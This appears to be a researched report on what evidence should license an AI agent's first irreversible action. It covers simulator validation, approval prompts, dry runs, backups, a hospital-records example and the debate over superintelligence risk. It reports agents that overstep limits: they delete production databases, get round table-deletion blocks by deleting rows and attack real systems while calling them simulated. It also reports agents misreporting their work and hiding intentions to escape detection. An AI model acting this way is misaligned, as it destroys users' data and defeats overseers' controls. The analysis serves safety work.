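In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would ideally be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard. The guidelines concern training, whereas Aurora's safety case covered a particular use of its trucks on a particular road.

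### No rule asks whether the simulator is right

None of these laws, proposals and company policies appears to require anyone to show that an agent's simulated trials predict what it does in reality. The nearest provisions are:

| Source | Status in late 2026 | Nearest provision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Thresholds that the developer sets before testing |
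| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Apparently in force | An approved plan for tests outside simulation |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Advice to test in realistic conditions |
| S. 5051 | Pending in committee in July | Optional certification by an outside body |
| OpenAI's reviews | Company policy | Attempts by models to escape the test environment |

OpenAI's escape tests check whether the environment is closed, which is different from whether it is accurate.

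The same omission exists in the EU, which is willing to regulate simulators and already requires car makers to validate theirs. Such validation is also possible for AI. OpenAI's researchers voluntarily compared their replayed conversations with what the model did after release, as described earlier.

Such a rule is harder to write for agents. A car maker can measure braking distance on a track, while an agent may use hundreds of programs that other companies change without notice. Regulators may therefore prefer to rely on human approval and the ability to undo actions, which require less knowledge of what the agent will do, though each can fail in its own way.

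### Asking a person first

OpenAI trained Operator, an agent it released in January 2025, to ask the user before consequential actions such as making purchases and sending emails. In tests on 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Newer agents may do better, but asking for approval only helps if the user considers the request. If an agent asked before 92% of its harmful actions and the user caught half of those, 54% of the harmful actions would still go ahead.

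People often override warnings and approve requests routinely. In a 2006 review of studies on prescribing software, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. But Anthropic found that experienced users turned on automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, while new users did so in about 20%.

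Those experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. This is reasonable when an agent is editing code they can restore, but stepping in comes too late for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Anthropic's response was a classifier, a second AI model that blocks risky actions and lets routine ones through. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier may be better than a user who approves everything, but its failure rate is high for irreversible actions.

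Asking for approval less often may keep people attentive. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only before those would make about eight requests per thousand actions. However, the software has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Replit's agent called a reversible deletion permanent, and the PocketOS agent ran a destructive command without checking what it would affect.

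### Dry runs and staged commits

In a dry run, a program lists what a command would do, without doing it. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud systems, can list everything it would create, change or destroy. An agent or a person can read the list before going ahead.

A dry run is a small simulation, so it can also be wrong. Terraform, for example, relies on a record of what already exists. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club website, was using Claude Code with Terraform on a new computer, but the record was still on his old one. Terraform treated his existing systems as missing, so it began to create duplicates. While trying to remove the duplicates, the agent deleted the real database, as TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports.

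The real system may also change between the dry run and the action, and a list of effects may leave out the most important one. For example, "Delete this volume" would have accurately described the PocketOS command, but a reader would not have learned from it that the volume also held the backups.

A staged commit separates preparing an action from making it final. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which the user either commits or cancels. Other users do not see the changes until the commit. An agent can similarly prepare an email as a draft or a payment as a pending transfer. A transaction uses the real database, so it can reveal errors that a dry run on a separate copy would miss. But it covers only that database. If the agent emails a customer while the transaction is open, cancelling the transaction does not recall the email.

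### Undo and limits on damage

GoEX, a system that Shishir Patil and colleagues described in 2024, combined undo with limits on damage. It was designed to let people check the result of an action afterward, because they often find this easier than judging the code beforehand. For a database, GoEX could hold the transaction open or run a second command that reversed the first. For files, it kept earlier versions. For other services, a language model wrote both the action and its reversal. The reversal also needs testing, since the model may get it wrong.

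Some reversals compensate for an action without fully restoring the earlier state. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for long database operations, which they called sagas. They split an operation into steps and gave each one a compensating step, so that if the fourth step failed, the program would compensate for the third, second and first in turn. An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car could cancel them in the same way, but the traveller may have to pay cancellation fees or find that the original seat is gone.

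In 2025 Yinfang Chen and colleagues built STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. If a set of changes leaves the system in worse health, STRATUS undoes them and tries something else. It succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of simulated faults. The method relies on measuring health correctly. If a repair restores the service but silently corrupts old records, the measurements may improve, and STRATUS then won't undo the repair.

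An action can also be reversible through one interface but not another. Railway already delayed some deletions so customers could change their minds, but the PocketOS agent used an older interface without the delay. Railway has since added it there. Amazon recovered Grigorev's lost data within 24 hours, but he could not have known beforehand that it would. After the loss, he kept more backups, tested every day that he could restore them, and protected the database against deletion.

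Even when nobody can reverse an action, its owner can limit the damage. Suppose the payment system limits an agent to refunds of $50 each and $1,000 a day. Mistaken refunds then can't cost more than $1,000 a day. With only the $50 limit, a thousand of them could cost $50,000. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a much weaker limit because the software can drop it, as happened to Yue.

It is harder to limit the harm from information an agent releases than to cap the money it can spend. A company can correct a mistaken email, but the recipient may have already read it. If an agent publishes a password, the company can change it before anyone uses it, but it has no similar remedy for a patient's published diagnosis.

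## What evidentiary bar should govern an AI agent's first irreversible action?

Existing rules for agents do not require evidence that a simulated trial predicts what the agent will really do. Engineers in other fields do require such evidence, and their practices suggest five conditions for an agent's first irreversible action:

1. Coverage: somebody has stated the simulator's domain of validation, and the action falls inside it.
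2. Comparison: engineers have compared simulated and real results for this agent, and the simulator predicted the real ones.
3. Record: the estimated chance of failure is consistent with how similar agents' first actions turned out.
4. Margin: the gap between the estimated chance of failure and the highest acceptable one is larger than the uncertainty.
5. Cap: if all of this is wrong, the harm still stays below a fixed limit.

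Researchers have already proposed some parts of this combination, but nobody appears to have published the whole for AI agents. It is a synthesis, as are the figures in the hospital example below.

### Testing the conditions

Two proposals come close to the coverage condition. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for AI systems in general, like those of automated cars. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) does this for agents in finance and lists 52 candidate uses. Each domain specifies the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. An operational design domain describes where the agent has to work, but the coverage condition also requires that somebody has checked the simulator there.

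Small differences can take an action outside that range. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) opened a transaction, deleted a table of orders and cancelled the transaction on each of four database programs. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB make such a deletion final immediately, so the table was gone. A rehearsal on PostgreSQL would therefore wrongly suggest that the deletion could be undone the same way on MySQL.

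The comparisons must use the same agent, with the same model, instructions, tools and permissions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise says a safety case should define the model, the software around it, its tools and its setting. The comparisons must also come from a reversible version of the action, such as copying records without deleting the originals.

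Pairing simulated trials with real ones also helps with evaluation awareness. If the agent behaves better in the sandbox than outside it, for whatever reason, engineers will see real failures that the simulator did not predict. This works only if the agent doesn't treat the real trials as tests too. Nobody appears to have proposed requiring these comparisons for agents.

The record condition adapts the FAA's rule for first flights, which prevents a company from relying on its own calculations when similar rockets have often failed. Applying this rule to agents is new, but Salako and Muhammad note that conservative Bayesian methods can already draw on experience with earlier, similar systems.

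The margin condition borrows the confidence ratio from helicopter certification. If n relevant trials produce no failures, the estimated failure rate is about zero, so the margin is simply the highest acceptable rate, p. The uncertainty is the rule-of-three bound, 3/n. Therefore

confidence ratio = p / (3/n) = pn/3

If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, 300 clean trials give a ratio of 1, and 420 give 1.4.

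Without the cap, a single oversight could make the other four conditions fail together, because they all depend on engineers knowing which circumstances matter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) states the principle behind the cap, which is that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. A low enough cap, such as the refund limits described earlier, can replace most of the other evidence.

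### Deleting a hospital's original records

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to move 500,000 patient records to a new system and delete the originals. Copying is reversible, because staff can check the copies and start again. The danger is that the agent judges the originals safe to delete when the copies are incomplete. Some gaps are hard to notice. For example, a record that has lost its allergy entry looks like the record of a patient with no allergies.

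The hospital decides to accept at most a 0.1% chance of losing any information permanently. Several kinds of evidence would not be enough:

- Ten thousand clean runs on invented patients put the failure rate in the sandbox below 0.03%. But the invented records lack the old date formats, scanned letters and duplicates of the real ones, so the runs do not cover the action.
- A doctor reads 3,000 randomly chosen copies and finds no errors. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of all the copies could still be wrong, which is 500 patients.
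- The agent reports that everything went well. Kaya and colleagues found that in at least 20% of the trials where an agent caused damage, it left no usable account of it, mostly because it ran out of turns.

Better evidence would start with a rehearsal on a full, isolated copy of the hospital's own database. A program the agent did not write would then compare every copied record with its original. Before deleting anything, the hospital could also switch off access to the old system for two weeks. If the pharmacy's software still depends on that system, somebody will notice, and staff can restore access.

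For the comparison condition, suppose the same version of the agent has already moved the records of 200 clinics that used the same software and kept their originals. Engineers rehearsed each move in the sandbox, and auditors later confirmed that the agent never wrongly declared the originals safe to delete. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below 1.5%. The record is good, but that bound is 15 times the hospital's limit. Showing that the agent meets the limit would take about 3,000 moves without a failure. Without a backup, the hospital should not let the agent delete anything.

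Now suppose the hospital keeps a backup of the originals for 30 days. A failure then causes permanent loss only if nobody finds it in time or the restoration does not work:

highest acceptable failure rate = 0.1% / (1 − share found in time × share restored)

If restoration works 98% of the time, the answer depends mostly on how hard the hospital looks:

| What the hospital does | Failures found within 30 days | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean moves needed |
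|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no backup | – | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| Keeps a backup and waits for patients to visit | 8% | 0.11% | about 2,800 |
| Keeps a backup and checks a sample | 80% | 0.46% | about 650 |
| Keeps a backup and checks every record | 97% | 2.0% | about 150 |

The 8% chance applies to an error in one record, if patients visit at random about once a year. If the error affected 50 patients, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them visited within the month. So even without active checking, the backup protects well against a large loss, provided that staff recognise the error, but offers little protection against a small one.

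The agent's 200 clean moves are enough only in the last row, where the confidence ratio is about 1.35. But if similar agents had lost information in one of 40 first deletions, the FAA's formula would put the chance of failure at 1.5/41, or 3.7%. That is above the 2% limit, so the hospital should find out why its own agent would do better.

The backup has to meet several conditions. Kaya and colleagues used scripts to make 22 typical mistakes in four database programs, and the minimum backups that the vendors recommend restored every protected row the mistakes had destroyed. But when AI agents worked on nine kinds of database without such backups, 392 trials ended in permanent losses, and in 215 of these the agent destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the data. In most of those 215 trials, the agent had been told to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. The models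 were small, so the rates may not apply to stronger agents, but a hospital could easily give the same incomplete instruction.

The backup must therefore be somewhere the agent cannot reach. Kaya and colleagues point out that the data in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases survived because of such backups. Restricting the agent's permissions is not a substitute. When the database blocked agents from emptying or deleting a whole table, they deleted its rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

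The hospital must also test the restoration under realistic conditions. In the scripted tests, nobody had added legitimate data between the backup and the mistake. After three weeks of normal work, restoring the whole backup would erase all the notes added since it was made, so staff need to be able to recover individual records.

Finally, the backup postpones the irreversible action to day 30, when the hospital erases the last originals. If a timer erases them automatically, nobody weighs the month's evidence. A named person should decide, and should keep the backup longer if the checks are unfinished. Storing and protecting a second set of confidential records for longer will usually cost much less than another 2,800 test moves.

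### Do engineering standards suit agents?

A car has a limited set of tasks, but an AI agent may book a flight and rewrite a database on the same day, so nobody can validate a simulator for everything the agent might do. But the coverage condition applies only to the irreversible action, and the agent can stop when it reaches one that nobody has assessed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* says agents should halt, refuse or ask for help outside their assessed domain.

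This relies on the agent recognising the boundary, and Claude Mythos 5 has already attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Software outside the agent should enforce the boundary where it can. Even deciding which actions are irreversible will take work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five levels of reversibility, using rules that account for each command's details. It covers 536 tools, but its draft ratings disagree with the tool makers' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

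Part of an agent's record can still count as evidence after its model is updated. This partly answers another objection, that developers update their models every few months and each update wipes out the record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with automated vehicles moving to new conditions. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, an assessor can be 84.4% confident that the failure rate is acceptable. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to about 89.9%, provided the assessor is already 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old.

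The same confidence is harder to justify for a new model. In the OpenAI data described earlier, the rates of more than half the kinds of misbehaviour changed substantially between releases. An old record should therefore count for less after an update, and engineers should repeat the most relevant comparisons. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends stating in advance which model versions a safety case covers and which changes require a new assessment. More simply, the hospital could keep the same version until the migration is finished.

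The record condition also needs data that hardly exist. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. Like the famous crashes discussed earlier, these cases give no failure rate, because the registry does not count the actions that went well.

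Until somebody counts those too, the estimates should be pessimistic. With no earlier cases, the FAA's formula puts the chance of failure at 50%. After ten clean cases, it falls to 0.5/11, or about 5%. A new kind of action would therefore need a low cap only briefly. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar approach for automated vehicles, confidence bootstrapping, in which developers limit risk early and expand use as safe operation accumulates.

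A strict bar could also do more harm than good, though simple checks, at least, seem to add little burden. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs to test a guard that requests approval before actions that are hard to reverse. The guard intercepted the relevant action in all 29 runs where they could attribute the action to an attack, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing intercepted it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added only nine requests for approval.

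Requiring a little evidence can help too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that undo correct work after someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. One safeguard blocked destructive commands until the agent cited new evidence that others could check or the user confirmed the request again. It reduced these unnecessary corrections by about 72%.

Auditing two hundred migrations takes far more work than requesting approval. But every hospital that uses the same version and software can share that evidence, and a good backup reduces how much they need. Few actions would require it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 individual actions and estimated that 0.8% appeared irreversible. Agents that take many small steps dominate such a sample, so the share would be much higher for an agent that mainly sends emails to customers.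 The bar should also be lower when waiting would do serious harm.

People don't have to meet such a bar either. A hospital may let a new database administrator delete records in her first week without calculating her failure rate. But a careful hospital would want a backup first, and it knows much more about how trained administrators behave than about how a new agent does. Her mistakes are also mostly independent of other administrators' mistakes. If 1,000 hospitals each have an administrator with an independent 1% chance of making a serious error, about ten will lose records. If they all use an agent with a 1% chance of a shared flaw instead, probably none will, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will. The hospitals can reduce this risk by letting one go first and waiting for the result.

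### When a failure would leave nobody to learn from it

The hospital can limit the harm from a failure, but that may not always be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Its online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, explains why they think testing cannot settle the matter. Researchers can test an AI and survive their mistakes only until it is powerful enough to kill everyone. After that, their methods have to work the first time.

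They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. Bob could first act as mock dictator of his town, but the townspeople could still overpower him, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could also convince an AI that it has a chance to seize power, but an AI that can be fooled this way differs from one that understands a real opportunity in detail. To predict the second AI's behaviour from the first's, researchers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and they cannot test that theory when the opportunity is real.

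If this is right, the bar cannot be met. Every comparison comes from Before, no similar case exists, and nothing caps the harm.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which holds that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Christiano agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn beforehand, for example by studying deception in weaker models. He expects capabilities to grow gradually, without one drastic jump, and training to continue as they grow. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single "pivotal act" by an aligned AI, because many smaller contributions could reduce the risk. But he warns that companies can build useful products without solving alignment, so nothing forces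 them to solve it in time.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, where he expects AI to improve continuously, giving society "more than one chance to get it right". Models would take on larger jobs step by step, and misaligned ones would cause visible failures long before they could kill everyone. He argues that the book's scenario would require models to hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks.

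One commenter on Barak's essay argues that even if progress is gradual, people must still generalise from failures they can survive to one they cannot. Another worries that AIs may learn to hide their intentions reliably long before they can take over. If so, researchers could catch and study only the less capable AIs, which may differ in important ways from those that escape detection.

Suppose developers safely expand what AI may do 49 times, and the 50th expansion is the first that could be fatal. By the rule of three, the 49 successes put the 50th's chance of failure below about 6% if it is like the others, as Barak's argument suggests, but they give no bound if it differs in kind. Barak could fairly answer that researchers learn much more from each step than whether it succeeded, such as whether deception is becoming more or less common. But that evidence would have to lower the bound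 far below 6% before anyone could reasonably stake every human life on the 50th expansion.

Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI. That is a good reason to doubt that disaster is certain, but licensing an action also requires evidence that it is safe. Christiano and Barak give reasons to expect relevant evidence to accumulate, but don't show that it already has. Until it does, the bar rules out any action that would kill everyone if it failed.

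### Limits on autonomy and wider resilience

One way to keep failures survivable is to limit how long an agent acts on its own. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes extending this limit in small steps. If there is strong evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, an agent may take T actions before a person has to intervene. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the limit and the evidence from shorter sequences to a regulator for approval.

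The proposal's advantage is that regulators can count actions without measuring the state of the whole world. But the number of actions is only a rough guide to danger, since the PocketOS agent deleted a database with one command. Osogami addresses this by excluding actions that are dangerous on their own, but somebody has to recognise them first. He also has no solution for separate agents whose actions combine by chance, and he notes that an agent could behave well until a chosen date.

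The evidence would also take time to collect. If each extension required 3,000 clean sequences, enough to put the failure rate below 0.1%, going from 10 actions to 1,000 one action at a time would take almost 3 million sequences. A popular coding agent could run that many, but an agent that migrates hospital records could not. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

Society can also prepare for agents that fail despite all these checks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat alignment as one of many defences and call resilience the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a bar that careful developers apply will not cover every agent. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than people can protect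 against the risks. If a hospital can work from paper for a day, or a power company can run its network by hand, any agent's mistake will do less harm, whether or not the agent was licensed.

This extends the cap on harm from one action to all of society, and may make some otherwise catastrophic failures survivable. But it works only if the defences do not fail when the agents do. Barak accepts that if AI models were deeply integrated into infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they could cause unlimited damage, possibly including human extinction. Some backups and emergency controls should therefore not depend on AI models.
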